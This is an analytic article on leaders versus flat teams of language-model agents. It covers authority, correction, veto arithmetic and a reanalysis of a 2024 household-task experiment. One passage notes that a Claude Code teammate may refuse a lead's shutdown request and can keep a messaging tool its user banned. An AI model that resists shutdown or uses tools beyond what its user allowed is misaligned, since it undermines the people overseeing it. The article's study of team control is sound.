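# Leaders and flat structures in teams of language-model agents, and whether leaders can be corrected

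## What it means for one agent to lead a team

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its task and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action, receives the result, and repeats. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a web search, a file editor or a calendar. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*(*t*). The model maps that history to an action *a*(*t*), the environment returns an observation *o*(*t*), and the action and observation become part of the history for step *t* + 1. If the history grows longer than the model can read at once, part of it is left out.

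A team is two or more agents working in the same environment. Kim and colleagues also specify its communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and its orchestration policy (how the team combines its members' outputs, whether one agent can overrule another, and when the work stops). Each member keeps its own history, so it knows only what it has seen and what others have told it. Two agents can therefore act at the same moment on different information about the job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare such teams to networks of computers, which also work in parallel on partial information and sometimes fail.

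A leader is an agent with authority to direct the others, and a flat team is one in which no agent has authority over another. Both terms describe how the designers set up the team, so an agent in a flat team may still start giving orders, though it seldom keeps doing so. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports on 707 runs in which agents shared a forum and had no assigned roles. Of those runs, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate, and in only five of the 149 did one agent give most of the instructions throughout. In one of the five, an agent spent about five hours splitting up the work and settling disputes, and wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions.

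*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) breaks directing other agents into explicit actions: telling an agent to explore a different line, making it revise or justify an answer, accepting the answer, and synthesising the accepted answers into one. A leader that only accepts work or sends it back does a different job from one that sets a shared goal and assigns separate lines of enquiry, and there is no reason to expect the same results from both.

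### A small job, first flat and then led

Suppose three agents have to find a bottle of wine, a carton of juice and a cupcake somewhere in a house and put them on the coffee table. The rules come from the household experiment in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Each agent sees only the room it is in and cannot see inside closed containers. It can hold two objects at a time and message any teammate at any distance. Each time step has a talking phase followed by an acting phase. In the talking phase, the agents take turns, and each may message everyone, message one or more teammates, or stay silent. In the acting phase, each agent picks one action from a list of available actions.

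In a flat team, every agent speaks, decides and acts. For example, Agent 1 might start in the kitchen, say that it will search there, and propose the bedroom for Agent 2 and the bathroom for Agent 3. Agent 2 then asks Agent 3 to help in the kitchen, so Agent 3 has two requests and no reason to put one ahead of the other. In the acting phase, each agent decides for itself. Agent 3 may go to the kitchen and open the same cupboards as Agent 1, while nobody searches the bathroom. If Agent 2 finds the juice in the bedroom a step later and announces it, each of the others has to work out what that changes. Guo and colleagues logged a similar conflict between requests, in which Agent 1 told Agent 3 to find the juice and check the bathroom cabinet, while Agent 2 told it to check the kitchen for the last bottle of wine.

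The designers now add one sentence to every agent's instructions, making Agent 1 "the leader to coordinate the task". The organisation prompt is the text that sets out who leads and how the team should work. The model, the house and the list of actions stay the same. Agent 1 sends Agent 2 to the bedroom and Agent 3 to the bathroom, and searches the kitchen itself. Agent 2 reports that it has found the juice and the cupcake. Agent 1 tells it to carry both to the table, and sends Agent 3 to the living room to look for the wine. Agent 1 decides who searches where, but all three agents still speak, and each still picks its own actions from its own list. Nothing prevents Agent 2 from ignoring Agent 1's message and opening another cupboard.

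### Three ways of making a leader

An agent that is made leader only by a sentence in the organisation prompt leads only as far as the other agents comply. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) is explicit about this in its account of report-writing teams. The software put a Manager agent's orders into a worker's instructions as an obligation, but a worker that ignored an order would have faced no penalty. Any obedience came from the way the model responds to authoritative wording.

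Designers can also make a leader by controlling the message channels. If each member can write only to Agent 1, Agent 2 can no longer tell Agent 3 that it has the juice. It has to tell Agent 1, which may or may not pass the news on. This gives the leader control over what the others know, which a prompt alone cannot do. In the "centralized" teams of Kim and colleagues, for example, links run only between an orchestrator and each of its sub-agents.

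The most forceful way to make one agent the leader is to give it sole control of the tools. In the house, only Agent 1 could pick things up while the others looked and talked, which would be impractical for fetching a cupcake. This arrangement is normal in an office, where one agent has permission to change the calendar or cancel computing jobs and the rest can only read the display. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of exclusive leader and an advisory leader, which has the final word by instruction while the members keep the tools.

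Real systems mix the three. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as separate design choices: which delegations the system permits, who receives each output, and who may modify a shared piece of work. A leader can have one kind of control and lack another. In the customer-service system of *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the orchestrator makes the plans and is the only agent that talks to the customer, but it plans without tools, and a database agent makes the tool calls. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places centralised and decentralised teams at the two ends of a range of delegated decision authority. A range is better than a yes-or-no label, but one range is probably not enough, because a team can restrict tool use tightly and messages only loosely.

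### Four degrees of correction

In the house example, suppose Agent 1 loses track of the juice and orders Agent 3 to search the bedroom for it, although Agent 2 is already carrying it. Agent 3 knows the order is pointless because it has read Agent 2's report. Its options for responding depend on how the team is set up.

If members may only obey, Agent 3 walks to the bedroom. If they may object, Agent 3 can point out that Agent 2 has the juice, but the order stands until Agent 1 withdraws it. If they may act against an instruction, Agent 3 can skip the bedroom and keep looking for the wine. Such an action is an override, whether or not the member had permission for it. (Kim and colleagues instead use the word for an orchestrator that overrules a sub-agent.) If members may replace the leader, Agents 2 and 3 can give the role to another agent.

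These do not form a simple ranking. In one version of the household experiment, the agents elected a new leader every ten steps and were instructed to follow whoever they elected. They could remove a leader but had no permission to contradict one.

Prompts are often vague about which degree they grant. The household experiment's correction permission, an instruction that lets members correct the leader, reads, "If the leader's instructions are not right, you can correct the leader". "Correct" could mean either telling Agent 1 about the mistake or going off to do the right thing. Members could do both, since every agent in that house chooses its own actions.

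An agent's prompt and its tools can allow different things. Members under an exclusive leader who are given the same sentence can only object, because they have no tools for doing anything more. With the advisory leader of Paliskara and colleagues, the tools allowed more than the prompt did. Users told their agents to go with the leader's decisions, but the tool for cancelling jobs didn't check ownership, so any agent could cancel any job at any time. In a smaller case from Agachan and colleagues, the prompt gave the Manager "absolute authority" to send corrupted work back, but the software cut it off after two returns.

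Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a product that mixes these powers. It is the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, in which a lead session creates teammates and assigns them work. Nobody can replace the lead during the session, but a teammate may refuse the lead's request to shut down if it explains why. Users can define a type of teammate without editing tools, but when teammates run inside the lead's own terminal, the software keeps their messaging tool available even if the user's list bans it. Such a teammate can still object to the lead's decisions even if it has no means to override them. The approval step for plans gives the lead no real authority, because when a teammate in planning mode submits its plan to the lead, the software approves it on arrival and the lead never reviews it.

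Only observation can show whether agents use the powers they have. An agent with permission to object, a way to do so and a good reason may still follow the leader's order.

### Four arrangements called centralised

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes centralised orchestration as a structure in which a single orchestrator holds decision authority over the whole collaboration. But in practice, "centralised" and related terms such as "coordinator" refer to at least four arrangements.

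One kind of leader leads a team of peers, as in the house. The other members exist before the leader acts, have the same abilities as the leader, start with the same goal and can talk to each other.

Another kind of leader creates helpers and instructs them. A helper in Claude Code starts with general information about the project and whatever the lead writes for it, but not the lead's earlier conversation. This matters for correction because a helper that knows only its own assignment will probably catch errors inside that assignment but miss an error in the lead's plan. A peer that knows the goal can notice when the leader has misunderstood it.

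Another arrangement is a single agent that serves every user, which Paliskara and colleagues call a coordinator and compare with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The coordinator sees all the users' requests and has no other agents to direct. If it beats a team, the reason may be that no information was lost between agents, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen if one member of the team took command. To find that out, the researchers had to add a leader to their teams as a separate condition.

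The last is pre-assignment, in which the experimenter divides the work before the run starts. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe centralised systems as ones where a node delegates tasks and integrates the results, and they describe their own pre-assigned teams as centralised, although no agent led them. A program sorted twenty coding subtasks by their dependencies and assigned them to agents in turn, giving any chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. The program knew every dependency in advance, made no mistakes about them and used no tokens on deliberation, none of which can be assumed of a leading agent. However, it could not reassign work when one agent turned out to be slow, as a leading agent could. A fast pre-assigned team is therefore evidence that a good division of labour helps, but it doesn't show whether a language model would produce one or how many tokens that would take.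 These teams also provide no evidence on whether leaders can be corrected, because they have no leader.

"Flat" also means different things in different studies. In the household experiment it means three agents talking freely. For Kwak it means undirected discussion that ends in a vote or a simple synthesis. The flat teams of Agachan and colleagues still contain a Manager, which passes work along a fixed sequence of roles and can comment on it but not send it back. Kim and colleagues also test "independent" teams, which have no leader and whose agents work without talking to each other before a final step joins their outputs. A team with a leader might easily do better than one of these teams but worse than another.

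### Measures and fair comparisons

The success rate is the share of runs that finish the job, so it depends on who decides that a job is finished. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted a run as a success if all twenty subtasks had the status "done" within 60 rounds. The agents set that status themselves, with no independent check that the code passed its tests. When a job has no clear finish, researchers use a score instead, such as a quality rating from a panel of language models or the result as a share of the best achievable one.

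Steps to completion counts the rounds of talking and acting that a team needs, so lower is better. It is a poor measure of time because, in the household set-up, a step with a long discussion counts the same as a silent one.

Speed-up is the clock time one agent needs divided by the clock time the team needs, or *S*(*N*) = *T*(1)/*T*(*N*) for a team of *N*. If one agent takes 60 minutes and three agents take 40, the speed-up is 1.5. If the three take 75 minutes, it is 0.8, and the extra agents have slowed the work down. Mieczkowski and colleagues averaged times over successful runs only. This is reasonable, but a structure that often fails can still look fast, so speed-up has to be read together with success rate.

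Communication cost is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, that agents send one another. Guo and colleagues report it per step, so a team with a higher reported cost can send fewer tokens in total. For example, a team that sends 60 tokens a step for 50 steps sends 3,000, while one that sends 55 a step for 60 steps sends 3,300. The agents' full token use also includes the text each one produces while reasoning and everything it has to read.

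Comparing a led team with a flat one can show the effect of leadership only if little else differs. If the led team has a stronger model in charge, any better results may come from the model rather than from having a leader. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) avoids this problem by running every agent in a team on the same model and repeating the experiment with five models. Agachan and colleagues mixed models, but gave each role the same model in both versions of a team. Differences in tools cause the same problem, since an agent with a better search tool will find more with or without a leader.

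The token budget is the easiest of the three to forget. A team produces more text than a single agent, and a single agent might also do better if it could produce that much text. Kim and colleagues therefore capped the total number of reasoning rounds, giving a single agent more rounds and each team member fewer. Rounds vary in length, so a limit on tokens is stricter. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* uses a token limit and counts the orchestrator's planning toward it. A fixed budget is the wrong test for someone with a deadline, who may gladly use more tokens to get a faster result. Without one, though, a comparison can overlook the tokens a leader uses to deliberate.

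Even careful designs can fail to isolate the effect of a leader's authority. Agachan and colleagues say that their two kinds of team differ in only one authority link, the Manager's power to force a revision. But the Manager with that power also read the team's entire shared record after every step, while the Manager without it read only the latest piece of work. Some of the difference in the teams' results could come from how much the Manager read.

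## What theory predicts about leaders and about correcting them

Two fields compared leaders with flat structures long before language-model agents existed. Distributed computing studies how networks of machines share work, and the economics of organisation studies how firms decide things when managers are slow and make mistakes. Their formulas show which facts about a job and a team matter, but they don't settle what agents will do.

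### Links, conflicts and bottlenecks

A team of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links if its members communicate only with their leader, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 if every agent can write to every other. For three agents, that is 2 links against 3, a small difference. For 16 agents it is 15 against 120, and for 32 it is 31 against 496. Drawing on distributed computing, Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that flat teams will spend more effort on messages, and that the problem will get worse as teams grow.

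The larger number is a worst case, since agents in a flat team need not use every link. The leader of a 16-agent team has 15 links, as many as each member of a fully connected flat team of the same size. Having a leader therefore reduces how much the other members read, but not how much the leader reads. It also means that news from one member to another must go through the leader, which takes two messages instead of one.

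The stronger argument for a leader is that it reduces conflicts between agents. Agents that work at the same time on partial information can overwrite each other's files, do the same subtask twice, or build on a result that a teammate has since changed. A leader that allows only one agent at a time to change a shared file prevents most of these conflicts. The leader also sees the whole task, which helps it choose who does what.

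The drawback is that everything waits for the leader. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* lists planning, communication and merging results as places where a central controller can hold up the work. The leader is also a single point of failure. *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, an older mathematical comparison of hierarchies and markets, treats vulnerability as a separate cost, alongside the costs of production and coordination.

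The analogy with computers is weaker here. When a central machine crashes, it stops responding, so the other machines can detect the failure and switch to a backup. A leading agent, however, can fail by sending clear, confident orders that are wrong. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that theories of distributed computing often assume well-defined faults, while the faults of language models concern meaning and occur with some probability. A backup is little use until someone notices that the leader is wrong, and the other team members are the obvious candidates to do so.

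Mieczkowski and colleagues also predict that centralised teams will be delayed more by stragglers, meaning members so slow that everyone else has to wait for them. This applies more to pre-assigned teams than to led ones, since a leader could give the straggler's task to a second member and use whichever result arrives first, as networks of computers often do.

### How much time a team can save

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, limits the speed-up that any team can achieve. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel and *s* agents share it equally, the speed-up is

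*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The term 1 − *p* is the fraction of the work that has to happen in sequence, and extra agents don't shorten it. For five agents, the formula gives a speedup of 3.57 when *p* is 0.9, 1.67 when *p* is 0.5, and 1.19 when *p* is 0.2. However many agents are added, the speedup cannot exceed 10, 2 and 1.25, respectively.

Those values of *p* match the three versions of the coding job that Mieczkowski and colleagues used. Of the job's twenty subtasks, eighteen were independent in the most parallel version, ten in the mixed version, and four in the most serial version. The teams' measured speed-ups mostly fell short of the limits.

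The law assumes that coordination takes no time. In an invented example where it does, a job takes one agent 60 minutes and *p* is 0.9. Five perfectly coordinated agents need 6 minutes for the serial part and 10.8 for the rest, or 16.8 in all. If, without a leader, two of the five duplicate each other's work throughout, the team has only four useful workers and needs 19.5 minutes. A leader that prevents the duplication saves 2.7 minutes, so it speeds the team up only if the others wait less than 2.7 minutes for its plan. If *p* is 0.2, the same duplication adds only 0.6 minutes, and almost any planning takes longer than that.

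So a leader can save the most time on work that divides easily. On serial work, dividing the job well saves little time, and a leader would be useful only if it made better decisions.

### Managers as information processors

Economists have asked a similar question about firms. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needed and how long it took to turn information into a decision. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, illustrate the model with a choice among *N* projects. Each manager handles one project per time step, comparing two at a time and keeping the better one.

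A manager working alone needs 240 steps to choose one of 240 projects. If a boss divides the projects equally among 15 subordinates, each takes 16 steps to pick one, while the boss does nothing. The boss then needs 15 more steps to compare the 15 winners, for a total of 31. Doubling the subordinates to 30 raises the total to 38, because they finish in 8 steps but the boss then has 30 winners to compare.

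In Radner's fastest hierarchy, every manager works from the start, including the one at the top. Each of 16 managers picks the best of 15 projects. Then half of them pass their winner to a neighbour, who compares it with their own. This leaves eight projects, and repeating the step leaves four, two and finally one. With *P* managers and *N* projects, the process takes *N*/*P* + log₂ *P* steps, which here is 15 + 4 = 19. The top manager hears directly from only four others.

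Schulte and Grüner added managers who make mistakes and found that Radner's hierarchy also chose better than both of the more regular hierarchies they compared it with, because a good project has to win fewer comparisons. If managers pick the worse of two projects one time in twenty, Schulte and Grüner's method gives Radner's hierarchy about a 56 per cent chance of choosing the best of the 240, compared with 45 per cent for a single boss over everyone.

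This result is an argument against the most common idea of a leader, a single agent that hands out work, waits, and then reads every answer. But the result depends on the task. When the task is to choose a maximum, managers can combine partial results in any order and grouping. Most software projects don't work like that, and an agent that merges two halves of a program may need to know what the other fourteen agents are doing.

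Hierarchies also cause delays that adding managers cannot eliminate. Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that combining *n* items takes time of at least order log *n*, however many people share the work. When the situation keeps changing, a manager who reads a subordinate's report also gives up the chance to look at something more recent. In one of their examples, the report is always worth less than a fresh observation, so each decision is best left to one manager even though additional managers cost nothing. Similarly, when a leading agent reads five members' summaries of a changing calendar, the summaries may cover more than the leader could see alone, but they are older than what it would see by checking the calendar itself.

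Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam model how people in a team form beliefs. In their model, as Agachan and colleagues summarise it, flat teams converge on similar but vague positions because everyone averages everyone else's view. A leader with a stable belief makes the team both united and decisive. The danger is entrapment, where the team settles on a mediocre answer so quickly that it stops looking for a better one. Agachan and colleagues doubt that the whole model applies to language-model agents. Members of the model's flat team all influence one another at the same time, while agents usually write in turn and read what came before. The people in the model also change their minds when the leader speaks, whereas agents may simply comply.

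### What a veto does to errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. An organisation's structure affects which mistake it makes more often. In the paper's hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In its "polyarchy", a project that one decision-maker rejects gets a second chance with another.

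Suppose two judges err independently, and each accepts a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If both must accept a plan, a good one passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If either judge's acceptance is enough, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.36. Requiring both to accept blocks nearly all the bad plans but also more than a third of the good ones.

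Giving a member a veto over the leader's plans is the stricter arrangement, and whether it is wise depends on how often the leader proposes bad plans and how much harm they do. Suppose four plans in five are good. One judge alone decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time, two judges who must both approve about 30 per cent, and two judges of whom either can approve about 10 per cent. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the veto makes decisions worse. It is better only when accepting a bad plan does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Deleting a customer's records probably does that much harm, while searching the wrong room does not.

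Each additional veto also blocks more good plans. If a leader's plan needs the consent of three members, and all four agents judge as well as before, only 41 per cent of good plans go ahead. Flat teams whose members can all act alone have the opposite problem. If five agents each act on a bad idea 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent.

Committees are a middle course. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses them together with the cost of each extra evaluation. With the same judges, a committee that requires two votes out of three would pass 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones. This is better than a single judge on both counts, but it requires three evaluations for each plan.

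All these figures assume that judges err independently, which is a bad assumption for agents that run on the same model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the judges lean the same way on every case. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no benefit. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

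Their formula predicts that, at a correlation of 0.6, the two judges with a veto will approve about 10 per cent of bad plans instead of 4 per cent. As the correlation approaches 1, every voting rule gives the same results as a single judge. A veto held by a copy of the leader could then be nearly useless. The experiment may overstate the problem for real teams, though, because its judges all looked at the same material. A member that has seen something the leader has not can catch an error that an identical model with only the leader's information would miss.

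### When permission to correct the leader helps

Correcting a leader means replacing its plan with something better, not just stopping it as a veto does, so the calculation needs one more quantity. The condition below is original arithmetic, not a published result about leaders, and its example rates are invented.

Let the leader's order be right with probability *q*. If members always obey, and right orders always succeed, the team succeeds with probability *q*. Now give the members permission to override. They override right orders at rate *f*, which turns success into failure, and wrong orders at rate *h*. An override of a wrong order succeeds with probability *r*. The team's chance of success becomes

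*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*hr*.

The first term covers right orders that the members leave alone, and the second covers wrong orders that they repair. Permission therefore helps only if (1 − *q*)*hr* is greater than *qf*.

Suppose a leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Strong members override half of its wrong orders, succeed in 80 per cent of those cases, and wrongly override 5 per cent of its right orders. The team's success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.84, four percentage points better than if members always obeyed. Weak members override 30 per cent of the wrong orders, succeed in half of those cases, and wrongly override 15 per cent of the right orders. Their team's success rate is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, nine points worse than always obeying. Weak members are twice as likely to override a wrong order as a right one, but they still lower the success rate because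 right orders are four times as common and half of their attempts to correct wrong orders fail.

Rearranging the condition gives the highest rate of mistaken overrides that a team can tolerate, *f* = *hr*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The limit falls quickly as the leader improves:

| Leader is right | Limit on *f*, weak members (*hr* = 0.15) | Limit on *f*, strong members (*hr* = 0.40) | Limit on *f*, perfect repair (*hr* = 1) |
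|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The strong members, with their 5 per cent rate of mistaken overrides, help a leader that is right 80 per cent of the time but slightly harm one that is right 90 per cent of the time. So a team that gets a better leader may need to stop letting members override it, unless the members improve too.

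Researchers have derived equations of the same form for answers that a model revises. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split a model's accuracy after self-correction into the right answers it keeps and the wrong ones it fixes. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) derives the break-even point and notes that, when 95 per cent of answers start out right, spoiling more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if every wrong answer is fixed. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies a similar rule to the separate facts in an answer. Repair is worthwhile when the share of missing or wrong facts is at least *d*/(*c* + *d*), where *d* is the rate at which repair damages correct facts and *c* the rate at which it recovers the others. The equivalent threshold for a leader is an error rate of 11 per cent with the strong members above and 50 per cent with the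 weak ones.

*Correction and Corruption* also gives an example of why it matters who corrects whom. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8 per cent of a set of problems alone. When it also saw worked solutions by a Mistral model, which alone solved only 34.6 per cent, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent. When the Mistral model saw Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 wrong answers, spoiled 10 right ones, and rose to 85.2 per cent. Neither model led the other, but a strong leader that revises its answers after seeing those of weak members also risks spoiling right ones.

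### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the four rates as independent, but they probably aren't. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that pushed a small 2024 model to find errors in its own answers. Averaged over three tests, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29 to 49 per cent, but the share of right answers it made wrong also rose, from 9 to 32 per cent. An instruction that encourages members to correct their leader could likewise raise both *h* and *f*.

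The leader's quality may affect the other rates too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and fixing it, and reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models make deeper errors. The models are old and were correcting themselves, so this is weak evidence about teams. If the result applies to teams, *h* and *r* fall as *q* rises, and the limits in the table are too generous for good leaders.

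On the other hand, the formula overstates the harm of overrides by assuming that overriding a right order always ruins the job. Agent 3 could ignore a sensible order to search the bedroom and still find the wine elsewhere. In the review experiments of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), some false rejections were harmless because the revision returned the same right answer. The paper's other results support the emphasis on the members' ability. On 100 problems, a reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy from 52 to 64 per cent, while a weak reviewer left it at 52.

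Under an exclusive leader, members can only object, so the leader's response matters as well. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measures this step separately for agents that solve mathematical problems, because a reviewer can correctly identify an error without the solver acting on the criticism. Suppose the leader can usually tell good objections from bad ones, and accepts 80 per cent of the weak members' valid corrections and 10 per cent of their mistaken ones. The success rate is then 81 per cent instead of 71, slightly better than with no objections. This requires the leader to recognise its own mistakes when members point them out, which it may not do.

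Members also use tokens and time to read and judge every order, including the ones they end up obeying. A gain of four points means one extra success for every 25 orders checked. For work that takes little effort and can be undone, that may not justify the checking, even when the formula predicts a gain from permission.

Errors shared by copies of one model reduce *h*, because a member that makes the same mistake as the leader won't notice it. Adding members may not help much even if they are independent. With three of the strong members, any of whom can override the leader, the team catches 88 per cent of wrong orders but also overrides 14 per cent of right ones, and success falls from 84 to 83 per cent.

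Deference reduces *h* in a different way, because a member may recognise that an order is wrong and follow it anyway. Experiments have since measured this in teams with a deliberately wrong leader. The formula also assumes that members without permission always obey, but real agents sometimes override orders without it. The benefit of adding a sentence of permission therefore depends on how much it changes *h* and *f*, and there is no benefit if members defer just as much after reading it, however good their judgement.

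## The 2024 household experiment that tested a leader and permission to correct it

The house with the wine, the juice and the cupcake comes from an experiment by Guo and colleagues. It was probably the first to test directly whether a leader helps a team of language-model agents and whether permission to correct that leader helps further. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama2-70B. All three models are several generations old, so the step counts don't show what agents can do now. The figures below come from the May 2024 text, and the abstract of the 2026 journal version gives the same conclusions.

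### The job and the prompts

The experiments took place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulated home where humanoid helpers do chores such as washing dishes or setting a table. The main experiments used one chore, preparing afternoon tea. The agents start in random places with every container closed, and a run ends only when the last item is on the coffee table. The outcome is therefore the number of steps, and the experiment does not measure whether a leader makes a team more likely to finish.

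Each agent ran the same model separately to write messages and to choose actions. Both uses received the organisation prompt, the goal, the agent's progress, and only the latest 12 messages and 20 actions. A leader could therefore give a pointless order because a teammate's earlier report was no longer in its input. This seems to have caused most of the natural mistakes in the experiment.

The basic instructions already discouraged chatter by telling agents that messages had a cost and that there was no need to be too polite. The flat teams got these instructions too, with the organisation prompt left blank.

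The fixed-leader prompt had only one sentence about leadership, which named Agent 1 as leader. A second sentence was added when agents were given permission to correct the leader. The prompt without it did not forbid correction, so the experiment compares explicitly permitting correction with not mentioning it. The election prompt also told the other agents to follow the leader's instructions, which the fixed-leader prompt did not.

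Here are the average steps to completion, with standard deviations, and the communication cost in tokens per step:

| Team | Organisation prompt | Steps | Tokens per step | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 | None (flat) | 57.75 ± 13.09 | 67.03 | 20 |
| | Fixed leader | 54.70 ± 8.92 | 54.73 | 20 |
| | Fixed leader, may be corrected | 50.70 ± 13.92 | 63.49 | 20 |
| | Elected leader | 49.20 ± 9.97 | 135.03 | 20 |
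| Three GPT-3.5 | None (flat) | 102.95 ± 21.88 | 53.73 | 20 |
| | Fixed leader | 92.90 ± 14.70 | 59.87 | 20 |
| | Fixed leader, may be corrected | 94.20 ± 16.22 | 60.53 | 20 |
| One GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 | None (flat) | 81.10 ± 18.35 | 54.00 | 20 |
| | GPT-4 leads | 73.30 ± 16.12 | 55.82 | 20 |
| | GPT-4 leads, may be corrected | 85.67 ± 14.52 | 61.57 | 3? |
| | GPT-3.5 leads | 75.65 ± 15.43 | 58.39 | 20 |
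| | GPT-3.5 leads, may be corrected | 72.33 ± 6.60 | 74.21 | 3? |
| One GPT-4, two Llama2 | None (flat) | 77.00 ± 2.94 | 119.48 | 3? |
| | GPT-4 leads | 83.67 ± 10.96 | 135.22 | 3? |
| | Llama2 leads | 76.00 ± 5.72 | 142.24 | 3? |
| Two GPT-4, three GPT-3.5 | None (flat) | 42.67 ± 4.03 | 98.03 | 3? |
| | GPT-4 leads | 39.67 ± 9.46 | 94.73 | 3? |
| | GPT-3.5 leads | 48.50 ± 9.50 | 96.53 | 2? |

A question mark means that the number of runs is inferred from the reported results. According to the caption of the main results figure, every group had 20 runs except the teams with human leaders, which had three. But steps are whole numbers, so an average over 20 runs must be a multiple of 0.05, and averages such as 85.67 and 72.33 are not. They are possible with three runs. For example, runs of 63, 77 and 77 steps have an average of 72.33 and a standard deviation of 6.60. All the rows marked "3?"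 fit three runs in the same way, and the last row fits two runs of 39 and 58 steps. These rows deserve very little weight, although they include some of the most interesting comparisons.

### How much the leader helped

A fixed leader reduced the number of steps in all three kinds of team with 20 runs: by 5.3 per cent for three GPT-4 agents, 9.8 per cent for three GPT-3.5 agents, and 9.6 per cent for the mixed team led by GPT-4. The paper's introduction includes a claim of improvements of up to 30 per cent for a three-agent team, but no leader in the table produced an improvement close to that.

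Guo and colleagues checked these differences with t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. The result, *t*, converts into *p*, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two kinds of team were equally fast. For GPT-3.5 they report *t*(38) = 1.71 and *p* below 0.05, where 38 is the total number of runs (two sets of 20) minus two. For GPT-4 they report *t* = 0.86 and *p* = 0.20, and for the mixed team *t* = 1.43 and *p* = 0.08. Calculating *t* from the means and standard deviations in the table gives the same three values.

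By the usual standard, only the GPT-3.5 result is significant, and even that depends on how the test is done. The tests are one-sided, meaning that they consider differences in one direction only, which halves *p*. A two-sided test for GPT-3.5 gives about 0.10. The standard deviations may also be slightly too small for a t-test, which requires dividing by one less than the number of runs when calculating them. Those in the three-run rows fit whole-number step counts only if the researchers divided by the full number of runs. If they did the same in the 20-run rows, the *t* for GPT-3.5 falls to 1.66 and the one-sided *p* rises to about 0.052.

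Teams with a leader took fewer steps in all three independent comparisons. Combining the comparisons, with each weighted by its precision, gives a reduction of about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 15 per cent. Adding the small runs, which are the Llama2 and five-agent teams under a GPT-4 leader, lowers the estimate to about 6 per cent, and the interval then just reaches zero. A small benefit is still the best reading. It could well be smaller on jobs where more of the steps must be done in order, because searching rooms is easy to divide among agents.

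The evidence that a stronger model makes a better leader is weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that GPT-4 leads better than GPT-3.5, and they print examples in which its instructions are more specific. But the mixed team took 73.30 steps under GPT-4 and 75.65 under GPT-3.5 (*t* = 0.47). The difference was nearly nine steps with five agents, but that comes from about five runs in total. The team with Llama2 did worse under GPT-4 (83.67 steps) than under Llama2 (76.00) or with no leader (77.00). Guo and colleagues call this result surprising, but each condition had only three runs, so it may be chance.

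### What the leader did to the volume of messages

The clearest effect of a leader was on talk, not speed. Three GPT-4 agents sent 18 per cent fewer tokens per step once one of them led, and the same kind of test gives a *t* of about 4.2, far beyond anything in the results for steps. Since the led team also finished sooner, its total for the whole job was about 2,990 tokens, against 3,870 for the flat team. (These totals multiply the two averages, so they are approximate.)

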